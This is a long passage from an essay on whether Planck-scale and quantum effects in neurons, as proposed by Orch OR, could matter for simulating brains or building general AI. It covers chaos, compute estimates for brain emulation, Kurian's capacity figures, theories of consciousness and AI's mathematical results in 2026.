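Chaos looks like an easier way for the Planck scale to matter, because small differences grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards one another. They ran each simulation forwards until one body escaped, then backwards to see whether the bodies returned to their starting points. With ordinary computer precision, about half of the 1,212 systems failed to return. More precision reduced the number of failures, but only slowly. From this trend, Boekholt and colleagues estimated that for three black holes of a million solar masses each, about a parsec (three light years) apart and with no overall rotation, up to 5% of systems would need precision finer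 than the Planck length to return to their starting points.

Not every path is so sensitive. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) compared 102,400 simulations whose neighbouring starting positions differed by 1/320 of a Planck length. Some regions were still chaotic at that scale, but others were regular, meaning that such differences do not grow into different outcomes. Both studies used Newton's equations, which treat positions as exact numbers, but nobody knows whether a position has any meaning below the Planck length.

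Under classical physics, the fluid in a neuron would be even more sensitive to Planck-scale detail than the black holes. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) models water at body temperature as a gas of billiard balls. With its figures, each collision multiplies a small error in a molecule's path by about 4.6, and collisions are about 10⁻¹² seconds apart. An error of one Planck length would grow to the size of a molecule after 38 collisions, which take less than 50 trillionths of a second.

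But water molecules don't follow exact paths that a Planck-length shift could alter. Albrecht and Phillips calculate that ordinary quantum uncertainty in the line of approach between two molecules is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ m, nearly half a molecule's radius in their model. That is about 10²⁵ times the Planck length, and it is enough to make the outcome of a single collision uncertain.

Quantum mechanics also limits what the shift could do later. The Schrödinger equation preserves the overlap between two states, so two isolated systems that start out almost identical stay as close as they began. If an atom's position has a quantum spread of σ, shifting it by a distance δ changes the probability of any later event by at most about δ/(2σ). Even for a narrow spread of 10⁻¹¹ m, a shift of one Planck length changes any probability by at most 10⁻²⁴. Shifting each of the roughly 10²⁶ atoms in a brain by a Planck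 length in a different direction would raise the limit to only about 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, however chaotic the brain is.

This limit applies to a single disturbance. A constant stream of disturbances could add up, but it would be a physical noise like the one in Diósi's equation, which experimenters can look for. The limit would also fail if the Schrödinger equation were wrong. Chaos could therefore make the Planck scale matter only if there were also persistent noise or a change in quantum theory.

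However, chaos can magnify the ordinary quantum uncertainty of atoms. Albrecht and Phillips suggest that this uncertainty affects the random motion of molecules in ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms enter and leave a neuron. The timing of nerve signals varies by about a millisecond, which they estimate is enough to change a tossed coin's rotation by half a turn. This is a plausibility argument that leaves out many details. If they are right, a person's coin toss is a quantum event, but it depends on uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which is 25 powers of ten above the Planck length.

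### Needing noise without needing its source

Some neurons are sensitive to noise. Heat makes their ion channels open and close at random, which produces electrical noise. *Channel noise in neurons*, by White, Rubinstein and Kay, reports that the relative size of this noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of channels. If each channel is open half the time, the current through 100 channels varies by about 10%, and the current through 10,000 varies by 1%. The variation matters most when a neuron is close to firing, because a few channels can then determine whether it fires.

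In *Stochastically Gating Ion Channels Enable Patterned Spike Firing*, Dudman and Nolan (2009) modelled stellate cells, neurons in a brain region that sends signals to the hippocampus. Real stellate cells often fire in clusters separated by silent periods. Without randomness, the model cell was silent until the input current reached 258 picoamperes and then fired steadily about six times a second. When its ion channels opened and closed at random, the cell began firing at about 246 picoamperes, its voltage fluctuated by 3 to 4 millivolts just below the threshold, and it fired in clusters.

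The flicker therefore helps these cells function. Mittal and Narayanan (2022), in *Heterogeneous stochastic bifurcations explain intrinsic oscillatory patterns in entorhinal cortical stellate cells*, likewise find that noise stabilises their electrical rhythms. But the cells' need for noise doesn't mean the noise must come from a particular source. Dudman and Nolan generated the flicker from a computer's random numbers, and it produced clustered firing. *Control of clustered action potential firing in a mathematical model* used deterministic channels with generic noise added from outside, and the clusters still appeared.

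Dorval and White (2005), in *Channel Noise is Essential for Perithreshold Oscillations in Entorhinal Stellate Neurons*, made a similar replacement in living cells. They used a drug to block the sodium current that causes most of the channel noise, then replaced it using a dynamic clamp, in which a computer continually measures a cell's voltage and injects the current that simulated channels would produce. The slow oscillations near the firing threshold needed random flicker, but simulated flicker was enough, so these oscillations don't depend on the physical origin of the natural flicker.

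A small change in one neuron can also spread. *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* reports that in awake mice, a few extra impulses in a single neuron quickly affected activity across the surrounding cortex. Other circuits suppress noise very effectively. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded neurons while mice touched objects with their whiskers, and found that the responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible. An unusual event in one neuron might therefore influence behaviour in some circumstances, but this sensitivity does not show what caused the event.

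Irregular firing also does not prove that there is a random source. The simulated neurons in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* follow fixed rules, yet their impulses look almost perfectly random and differ from trial to trial, even without external noise. Either channel noise or complicated but deterministic activity could therefore cause the variable firing thresholds that Hameroff and Penrose cite.

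### What a real dependence would look like

The replacement experiments suggest a general test. An experimenter would block a natural source of variation in a neuron or a network, substitute computer-generated noise with the same strength, timing and statistics, and measure how well the system performs its task. If performance did not change, the function would not depend on that source. If performance fell and better imitations did not restore it, the natural variation would contain something useful that the imitations lacked.

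This test could reveal an influence that looks random by itself. A message encrypted with a random key used only once is indistinguishable from noise, but replacing it with real noise destroys the message for anyone who has the key. Similarly, a non-computable choice might produce the usual quantum frequencies and still be correlated with what the brain needs at that moment. Replacing the outcomes with random ones would reveal this correlation even though counting them would not.

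A failed replacement would not by itself be evidence that gravity matters, because the replacement might just lack an ordinary chemical signal. To implicate gravity, an experiment would have to show that the effect varies with E_G, which depends on the masses of nuclei and how far they move. One could grow neurons with oxygen-18 in place of oxygen-16. Neither isotope has nuclear spin and their chemistry is almost the same, but the heavier nuclei would increase oxygen's contribution to E_G by 27%, and the total for a typical protein by roughly 8%. If Orch OR is right, this should shorten the time to collapse. Small chemical differences between the isotopes could also change a neuron's timing, so the experiment would need other isotopes and controls to separate the two effects.

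Nobody has done a replacement experiment on microtubules, and it would be much harder than one on ion channels. A dynamic clamp works because physiologists know how a channel's state affects the cell's voltage. Hameroff and Penrose would have to specify how a tubulin's state affects firing before an experimenter could imitate the effect without the collapse.

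## What it would cost to compute a brain at each level of detail

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much of its physics the simulation must copy. If the signals between neurons are enough, common estimates are around 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ operations per second, which a handful of AI chips can perform. If the state of every tubulin matters, the simulation needs about 10²⁷. Tracking every Planck-sized cell of space in the brain would take more than 10¹⁴⁴ operations per second.

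### From synapses to molecules

Hameroff and Penrose multiply 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ synapses per neuron and 10² signals per second at each synapse, which gives 10¹⁶ operations per second for the whole brain. A hundred signals per second is well above the brain's average, but a computer may need several arithmetic operations to model each signal.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how fast a computer would have to be to perform the brain's tasks, such as reviewing a scientific paper, whether or not it worked like a brain. In his main method, he assumed that synapses receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second and that modeling each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He also scaled up from artificial systems that do some of the work of the retina or the visual cortex. He concluded that 10¹⁵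 operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He left out quantum processes and microtubules, which amounts to assuming they don't matter.

The brain's energy use sets a rough ceiling on how much it can compute. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a limit known as Landauer's principle, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives a lower ceiling for a classical brain, 6 × 10²⁰ bits per second.

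In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and running a faithful software model of it. They distinguished eleven levels of detail, from the abstract modules of early AI down to quantum interactions between molecules. They estimated that simulating a network of spiking neurons (level 4) would take 10¹⁸ operations per second. Including the electrical state of the cell membranes (level 5) would raise this to 10²², and adding the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters (level 6) would raise it to 10²⁵. Most participants at a workshop expected one of these three levels to be enough, while two thought that early emulations might have to include the states or locations of protein complexes. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that emulation at the quantum level may be infeasible, partly because quantum mechanics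 limits what a scan can reveal.

Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, count physical events in the brain rather than arithmetic operations. If each neuron fires ten times a second and each of its 10³ synapses releases 10⁴ neurotransmitter molecules per impulse, about 10¹⁹ molecules bind to receptors every second.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
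| Information in nerve impulses | a few × 10¹² | Only the pattern of impulses counts (Lloyd and Reilly) |
| Signals at synapses | 10¹⁶ | One operation per signal (Hameroff and Penrose) |
| The brain's tasks | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | 1–100 operations per signal (Carlsmith) |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | Level 4 of the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap |
| Neurotransmitter molecules | 10¹⁹ | One operation per binding event (Lloyd and Reilly) |
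| Electrical state of membranes | 10²² | Level 5 of the roadmap |
| Metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | Level 6 of the roadmap |
| Tubulins | 10²⁷ | 10⁹ per neuron, each switching 10⁷ times a second |
| Atoms | 10⁴³ | 10²⁶ atoms, 10¹⁵ time steps a second, 100 operations per atom per step |
| Planck cells | 5 × 10¹⁴⁴ | One update per cell per Planck time |

Some of these figures count events in the brain, and others count the arithmetic a computer would need to model such events.

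More recent work has not settled on a single number. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ operations per second and 10¹⁵ bytes of memory, but gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and says the question has no standard answer.

Japan's Fugaku supercomputer exceeded that range in 2020, at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. An AI chip of the kind used in xAI's Colossus cluster, which opened in 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. The largest AI clusters of 2026 are roughly equivalent to a million such chips, or 10²¹ operations per second. That is a million times Carlsmith's central figure, a tenth of the roadmap's figure for the electrical state of membranes, and a millionth of the figure for tubulins.

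Memory and the speed of connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They estimate that even a fairly simple electrical model of a human brain, with five compartments per neuron, would need a cluster close to the size of Colossus.

### The estimate for tubulins

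Hameroff and Penrose assume that each of a neuron's 10⁹ tubulins switches between two states 10⁷ times a second. That gives 10¹⁶ operations per second for one neuron, which equals their synaptic estimate for the entire brain. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 10²⁷, which they describe as a huge potential increase in the brain's capacity.

Heat is a serious problem for this estimate. If every switch erased a bit, the brain would have to give off at least 3 megawatts of heat. It actually runs on 20 watts, which would provide only 2 × 10⁻²⁶ joules per switch, about 200,000 times less than the typical thermal energy of a molecule.

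A computer can avoid Landauer's limit if its steps are reversible, meaning that each state determines the one before it. A quantum computation is reversible until it ends in a measurement or collapse. Even if 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins each lost one bit in every collapse, at 40 collapses a second, the unavoidable heat would be only a few billionths of a watt. But the figure of 10²⁷ operations per second comes from the classical model, where each tubulin's next state depends on its neighbours. Such rules generally lose information, and switching in warm, wet tissue also causes friction. A real brain is therefore very unlikely to come close to 10²⁷ classical operations per second.

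It is also unclear what so many operations would be for. Lloyd and Reilly's figure for nerve impulses works out to a few tens of bits per second for each neuron, which would be very little output for ten thousand trillion internal steps a second. A neuron could work this way, since a computer can also run for hours to produce a yes or a no, but someone would have to show that the neuron's output depends on those steps.

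### Planck cells and the limits on information

At the extreme, a simulation would update every cube one Planck length across in the brain once every Planck time. Each cube has a volume of 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ cubic metres, so a brain modelled as a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres contains about 3 × 10¹⁰¹ of them. Updating each one 1.9 × 10⁴³ times a second would take more than 5 × 10¹⁴⁴ steps per second. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the observable universe can have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations in its entire history.

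This is the cost of one very wasteful way to program a simulation. It does not measure how much information the brain contains, because the calculation treats every cell as if it could change independently of all the others. Physics doesn't allow that. According to a limit found by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, an object with energy E inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

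bits. Even if E includes all the energy in the brain's mass, 1.35 × 10¹⁷ joules, the result is 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. That is about 10⁵⁹ times smaller than the number of Planck cells.

Gravity helps explain the gap. Confining a disturbance to one Planck length takes energy equivalent to roughly one Planck mass. A sphere the size of a brain would become a black hole if it contained more than about 4.5 × 10²⁵ kilograms, or eight times the mass of the Earth. That mass is enough for only about 2 × 10³³ such disturbances, so nearly all of the 3 × 10¹⁰¹ cells would have to stay undisturbed. The black hole would hold far more information than a brain, but the amount depends on its surface area, not its volume.

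| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Memory, as estimated in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | about 10¹⁶ |
| Exact microscopic state of 1.5 kg of water at body temperature | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Bekenstein bound for a brain | 2.6 × 10⁴² |
| Black hole the size of a brain | 8 × 10⁶⁷ |
| One bit per Planck cell | 3 × 10¹⁰¹ |

The brain is mostly water, so the second row is a fair estimate of the information needed to specify its full physical state, about four bits per atom.

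Energy also limits speed. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* uses Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin's theorem that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, so it can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. For 1.5 kilograms, the limit is 8 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, about 10⁹⁴ times fewer than the Planck-cell simulation would need. Approaching this limit would require turning all the mass into usable energy, and Lloyd compares the memory of such a computer to a thermonuclear explosion. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each nucleus and computes with electrical forces, he estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

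These limits apply to what the brain could do. A computer that simulates it may need more steps, especially if the brain uses large entangled states. Describing a general state of n two-state systems takes 2ⁿ numbers, so each additional tubulin doubles the memory required. A general state of just 338 tubulins would take more numbers than there are Planck cells in the brain, and Orch OR needs 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. No ordinary computer could store such a state, although a large enough quantum computer could represent it with one qubit per tubulin. For an ordinary computer, entanglement could be a far greater obstacle than the small size of the Planck length, but only if the tubulins stayed coherent, which the estimates of decoherence make very unlikely.

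### Kurian's estimate of the capacity of life

The biophysicist Philip Kurian, who helped to measure ultraviolet superradiance in microtubules, argues that biologists have greatly underestimated how much living things compute. In *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (2025), he estimates that a neuron can perform at most about 10³ operations per second by firing, because each impulse takes about a millisecond. He calculates that superradiant states in the protein fibres of a single axon could perform up to 10¹³ operations per second. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons could perform up to 10²⁴.

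Kurian then assumes that every cell with a nucleus contains about 100 such fibres and estimates 10⁴¹ operations per second for all life on Earth. He puts the total over the planet's history at no more than about 10⁶⁰ operations. This is close to the number of Planck times since the Big Bang and to the square root of 10¹²⁰, the number of operations possible for the observable universe. He conjectures that these quantities are related.

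The two numbers match only loosely. The Earth is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so 10⁴¹ operations per second over that time add up to about 10⁵⁸ operations, not 10⁶⁰. About 8 × 10⁶⁰ Planck times have passed since the Big Bang, which is several hundred times more.

Energy is a more serious problem. A superradiant state decays by emitting an ultraviolet photon, which carries about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If each operation uses one photon, 10⁴¹ operations per second need 7 × 10²² watts, about 400,000 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Kurian calculates that a maximally superradiant human brain would give off up to 10⁵ watts. He considers this sustainable because it would take 30 years to use up 0.1% of the energy in the brain's mass. But a brain gets its energy from food and cannot draw on its mass. If all of its 20 watts went into ultraviolet photons, it could produce about 3 × 10¹⁹ per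 second, some 35,000 times too few for 10²⁴ operations per second.

Kurian presents his figures as upper bounds, and they rest on the modest increase in fluorescence that Babcock and colleagues measured. *Morphological computational capacity of Physarum polycephalum* (2025), a later paper he co-wrote on slime mould, more cautiously calls the corresponding bound "predicted and prospective" because nobody has yet observed superradiance in that organism's fibres.

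Lloyd and Reilly tried to verify Kurian's results and got very different numbers. They counted the chemical bonds that form or break in living things and estimated 10³³ to 10³⁵ operations per second for all life, or 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² over its history. *Life's Energy and Information* cites an older estimate of 10³⁵ bits per second, which assumes that organisms use only about the thermal energy of one molecule to process each bit. These estimates at least fit the energy that life receives from the Sun, but they depend on what counts as an operation. By Lloyd and Reilly's count, a human body performs 10²⁰ to 10²² operations per second, about as many as they estimate for all the world's computers. At most a few percent of these take place at the brain's synapses, since the count also includes chemical reactions elsewhere in the body, such as digestion.

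An event in the brain contributes to cognition only if it carries information that affects what the person perceives, remembers or does. Neurotransmitter binding often meets this condition because it changes the receiving neuron's voltage. Nobody has found anything in a neuron that responds to the output of a superradiant state in a way that affects perception, memory or action. According to Kurian, life mostly computes the motion and interaction of its own particles. The particles in a stone also move and interact, and a 1.5-kilogram stone has the same limit of 8 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second as a brain of the same mass.

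### Copying a brain and doing what it does

The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap separates two goals that people often confuse when they estimate brain computation. Suppose a brain in state x receives an input I, moves to a new state f(I, x) and produces an output g(x). A *simulation*, in the roadmap's sense, gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by any method. An *emulation* also follows the same rule f, at some chosen level of detail, so it behaves like the brain for the same reasons.

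Even an emulation can leave out a lot of detail. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces its memory and processor but not the currents in its transistors. This works because the machine's logic does not depend on the exact currents, which the roadmap calls scale separation. Turbulent fluids lack it, so a model of only the large swirls goes wrong. The roadmap assumes that brains have scale separation at some level above the atom. It also assumes that any non-computable processes in brains have no effect on behaviour, which Penrose rejects.

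Chaos probably makes a perfect match impossible. The roadmap suggests a more sensible standard, which is to keep the model's errors smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original brain might have done.

Matching a brain's performance on tasks could take much less computation than emulating the brain. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers better than any person, using a tiny fraction of the operations a brain performs. Carlsmith estimates the computation needed to match task performance, and he points out that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. The computation listed in the table for the deeper levels is therefore not a minimum requirement for intelligence.

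But matching outputs in one setting doesn't guarantee a match in others. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, yet invent an answer when asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

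Simulating a brain requires measurements that faster computers cannot supply, as the roundworm *C. elegans* shows. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating them takes negligible computing power by current standards. Yet Carlsmith noted in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. The models that Zanichelli and colleagues describe in 2025 reproduce only specific behaviours. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one responds to the others.

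## What the theories imply for building general AI

Whether quantum effects inside neurons limit AI depends on what they contribute. They might contribute nothing to thought, or only something a computer can calculate. A non-computable collapse of the kind Penrose proposes might produce conscious experience without adding to anyone's abilities, or all human understanding might depend on it. Digital AGI would be impossible only in the last case, which AI's mathematical results in 2026 have made much harder to defend.

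| Role of quantum effects inside neurons | Digital computer | Quantum computer | Device built to use gravitational collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AGI is possible | Faster at certain problems | No advantage |
| Computable | AGI is possible, though some abilities might be slow | Could reproduce the effects efficiently | No advantage over other sources of randomness |
| Non-computable collapse produces experience only | AGI is possible but would feel nothing | The same | Might be conscious |
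| Non-computable collapse produces understanding | AGI is impossible | AGI is impossible | The only candidate for AGI |

### If the effects are absent or computable

If quantum effects play no role in thought, the remaining obstacles to AGI are software, training and ordinary hardware. Gravity might still collapse superpositions, as Diósi and Penrose propose, but AI developers could ignore this effect. Whether a digital AGI would be conscious would remain open, because some theories tie consciousness to life or to a system's physical wiring for reasons unrelated to quantum mechanics.

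In *Can computers become conscious?*, a published version of his talk at a 2016 symposium, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies to Penrose by defending the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a computer with access to random numbers can simulate the laws of physics to any desired precision. If the thesis is right, the computable case includes any quantum effect in a neuron, even a gravitational collapse with a random outcome. A digital computer could then simulate the effect, and the only open question would be how long that would take.

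Simulating a brain on a classical computer could take extremely long if neurons used large entangled states. An AGI developer could avoid this problem by finding another way to do the same tasks, but someone who wanted to copy a particular person's brain might not be able to. Aaronson points out that if a person's identity or behaviour depends on quantum information, nobody can make an exact copy, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. Even a few isolated quantum bits would be enough to prevent exact copying. Quantum effects could therefore rule out uploading a person to a computer without preventing AGI.

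### What a quantum computer can add

Penrose wants the brain to be much more powerful than a quantum computer, though people often assume he regards it as one. As Aaronson explains in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*, a quantum computer cannot solve any problem that is non-computable for an ordinary computer.

An ordinary computer can simulate n quantum bits by storing the 2ⁿ numbers that describe their state, updating them after each operation and calculating the probability of each result. The time and memory this takes quickly become impractical as n grows, but the definition of computability allows unlimited amounts of both. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, so a quantum computer can't solve it either, because an ordinary program could then solve it by simulating the quantum computer.

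The advantage of a quantum computer is speed, and only on certain problems. It could factor large numbers and simulate some physical systems far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. Aaronson notes that quantum computers do not seem able to solve even NP-complete problems efficiently. In these problems, such as finding a timetable that meets certain conditions, checking a proposed solution is easy but finding one seems hard. Penrose's theory requires the brain to do something far harder than solving such problems.

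Aaronson gives four reasons to doubt that the brain is a quantum computer of even the ordinary kind:

- Factoring numbers and similar tasks would hardly have helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
- People show no sign of being unusually good at the tasks that quantum computers speed up.
- The brain is hot and wet, which makes coherence over long distances hard to maintain. Aaronson considers this very strong evidence but no longer conclusive, because physicists now know how to correct errors in quantum computers.
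- Quantum computation would not explain consciousness, which is usually the reason for proposing it.

In *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (2006), Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues argued that quantum effects have the wrong timing for neural processing, and that no psychological evidence suggests consciousness or mathematical thinking needs a quantum explanation.

These arguments make it unlikely that people have a quantum speed-up that digital AI lacks. If people did, developers could give an AI the same advantage by connecting it to a quantum computer.

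### If collapse produces experience but no extra ability

Suppose gravity collapses quantum states in microtubules and each collapse is a conscious moment, but the outcome of a collapse doesn't affect how well a person thinks. A digital computer could then do all the intellectual work humans do without feeling anything. No conversation would reveal this, because the machine could describe tastes and pains as fluently as a person does.

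If a computer could describe experiences as people do without any quantum collapses, then people's reports would be poor evidence that collapses cause experience. Aaronson adds that non-computable powers would not make consciousness less mysterious, because a device that could solve the halting problem seems to him just as "robotic" as an ordinary computer.

In Orch OR, a quantum computer would not become conscious simply by using superpositions. Engineers store quantum bits in things such as spins and small electric currents, which move so little mass that gravity would take far too long to collapse a superposition. Measuring the result involves a larger mass, but under the theory a collapse in disorganised surroundings does not amount to consciousness.

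A device built for the purpose might be conscious, since nothing in the theory restricts the right kind of collapse to living tissue. Hameroff and Penrose's estimate for bare nuclei is that a 25-millisecond conscious moment would need about 4 × 10¹⁴ carbon nuclei in one superposition. The builders would also have to reproduce whatever organisation turns a collapse into a conscious moment, which the theory does not specify precisely. Even if they succeeded, they would have no physical measurement to confirm that the device was conscious.

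### How recent frameworks classify the quantum objection

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies 14 objections to the idea that a digital system could be conscious. It sorts them by whether they concern what the system can do (level 1), the algorithm it uses (level 2) or its physical construction (level 3), and grades each by its force. Degree 1 objections imply that consciousness depends on something besides computation, but that a digital system might still be conscious. Degree 2 objections imply serious practical difficulties, and degree 3 objections imply that digital consciousness is impossible.

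Campero and colleagues place Orch OR under two headings. They classify the argument from Gödel's theorem as level 1, degree 3, because it concerns an ability that no digital system could have. They classify objections based on quantum properties as level 3, and rate them degree 1 if quantum computation counts as digital and probably degree 3 if it doesn't.

That distinction suits a theory in which consciousness requires a quantum computation, but it fits Orch OR badly. Hameroff and Penrose identify a conscious moment with the physical collapse that ends the computation. A program that calculates the outcome of a collapse does not displace any nuclei, so under the theory it would not be conscious, however "digital" is defined. Orch OR's physical claim is therefore a degree 3 objection to consciousness in ordinary computers. It is an objection to their intelligence only if the claim about understanding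 is also true.

Prentner (2025), in *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation*, proposes three tests for AI systems, which examine how a system talks about experience, how it handles unfamiliar problems, and whether its internal representations include something like a self. The tests do not depend on what the system is made of. Prentner sees no logical conflict with Orch OR, but thinks an ordinary language model is unlikely to be conscious if the theory is right. Developers of an AI with quantum hardware would have to show that quantum effects influence its relevant actions. Hameroff and Penrose have to show the same for neurons, and the link from collapse to behaviour is the least developed part of their theory.

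Some arguments against consciousness in digital machines don't rely on quantum physics, so refuting Orch OR would not refute them. *Un article de Google DeepMind soutient que les LLM ne seront jamais* (2026) describes an argument by Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that computation always depends on a being with experience who has organised the world into symbols. On this view, simulating consciousness does not produce consciousness, just as simulating photosynthesis does not produce sugar.

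### An agent has to copy information

If the brain does use quantum states, they cannot make decisions on their own. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) assume that an agent must be able to model its world, use the model to predict the results of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. They ask whether a system could do this if it only followed the Schrödinger equation, without decoherence or collapse. McQueen is the philosopher who defended Orch OR against the radiation searches.

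Someone deciding whether to walk to work or take the bus has to use the same information about the weather twice, once to imagine each journey. A classical computer can easily copy the information to do this, but copying is a serious problem for quantum information.

Suppose a machine correctly copies a quantum bit when it is in the state |0⟩ and when it is in the state |1⟩. Because the Schrödinger equation is linear, the machine's effect on a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ follows from its effects on the two parts. The result is

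α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

Two genuine copies would instead be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

These are the same only if α or β is zero, so the machine fails for every superposition, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. A state can be copied perfectly only if it belongs to a known basis, a set of fully distinguishable alternatives such as |0⟩ and |1⟩.

A quantum agent could remove a state from its surroundings instead of copying it, but the state would then no longer be there to act on. It could also make imperfect copies. The best possible fidelity for two copies is 5/6 each, where 1 is perfect and a random guess averages 1/2. For M copies it is (2M + 1)/(3M), so an agent comparing ten actions would have to work with copies of fidelity 0.7.

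Even with an unlimited supply of perfect copies, the agent could not always choose the better of two actions by trying each on a copy. Adlam and colleagues prove that no operation allowed by the Schrödinger equation always selects the action that brings the state closer to the agent's goal. An operation that chooses correctly when one trial clearly succeeds and the other clearly fails will generally apply a mixture of both actions when the trials end in superpositions. Adlam and colleagues tested four quantum circuits on 26 states and got an average fidelity of about two thirds. With perfect copies, a circuit that tried only one action did as well as one that compared two.

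These problems disappear if all the states belong to a basis the agent knows. Decoherence provides such a basis in everyday life by giving objects definite positions, so ordinary agents can copy what they need. The result is therefore no obstacle to AI on quantum computers, which already rely on classical equipment to prepare their inputs and read their outputs.

Adlam and colleagues pose a dilemma for Orch OR. If the quantum system in the microtubules has no information about the basis in which its input is encoded, it cannot copy that input. If it has this information and only turns one basis state into another, it is doing classical computation and its quantum properties seem redundant. If it creates superpositions, the theory must explain where the system stores the information about the basis.

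Hameroff and Penrose have a reasonable answer. A quantum computer that factors a number receives the number in a known basis, passes through superpositions and outputs an ordinary number. The quantum steps aren't redundant, because they make the calculation faster. Likewise, in Orch OR, synapses write classical information into the tubulins and every computation ends in a collapse, so the theory doesn't require a purely quantum agent.

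Adlam and colleagues leave open a hybrid of this kind, with classical decision-making and quantum consciousness. They object that the experience is supposed to be the collapse itself, and that different experiences could leave the same final state, so it is unclear how an experience could contribute to memory or decisions. This objection is most damaging if collapse produces only experience, because people can remember and describe how things felt. If collapse also produces understanding, its contribution could be which alternative survives, which the final state of the tubulins would record.

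### If understanding itself requires collapse

Penrose and Hameroff do not separate consciousness from understanding in the way these cases do. The article about Lerchner also quotes an interview in which Penrose rejects claims that AI is self-aware and predicts, citing Gödel's theorem, that it will never be conscious. In the 2024 conversation that FQxI posted in November 2026, he still places consciousness beyond computable physics. Hameroff took the same position on a podcast in January 2026, according to ForbiddenKnowledgeTV's *Why Computers Will Never Be Able to Replicate Consciousness* (2026), reportedly saying that conventional computers cannot achieve awareness and that AI lacks experience, understanding and free will. This fringe website is not a reliable source, but its summary agrees with his published work.

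In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose contrasted his position with that of the philosopher John Searle, who held that a computer could simulate a mind's behaviour without real understanding. Penrose held that no computer could even simulate it. His claim is more useful for AI research because it is a prediction about what machines can do. Aaronson notes that it would also be reassuring, since machines couldn't displace us if they couldn't match our abilities. On Searle's view, machines could still displace us, because they don't need experience to do our jobs.

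Penrose concedes that a huge lookup table of stored answers could reproduce a person's behaviour, but he does not count the table as a proper simulation. Aaronson argues that this is a retreat to Searle's view, and asks what distinguishes the two positions if matching a person's behaviour is not enough.

The most charitable answer he can find is that Penrose means a program of realistic size, far smaller than a list of all possible conversations. That would be a substantial claim, but it is about how much computation is needed, which Gödel's theorem does not address. Nobody has proved that no small program could simulate a person. But experience with AI models can test the claim, because a model is vastly smaller than a table of every proof it might be asked to find.

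For the same reason, a quantum computer would not help if Penrose were right, and only a device that used his non-computable collapse could be an AGI. Building one would take more than a large superposition, because if the outcomes of the collapse were random, the device would only generate random numbers. Its designers would need to know the non-computable rule and how to use the outcomes it produces, but nobody has written an equation for the rule. They could perhaps manage without an equation by growing the machine from living neurons, since evolution produced brains without one.

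### AI's results in mathematics

Mathematics is a fair test of Penrose's claim, because he drew his argument from it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved at least 372 of the roughly 4,000 long-standing problems it gave them. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), each solution took about three hours of reasoning on average. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that most came from a single prompt, with no human mathematician guiding the work. One of the new results is about computability itself and is related to Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns whether an algorithm can determine if an equation has whole-number solutions.

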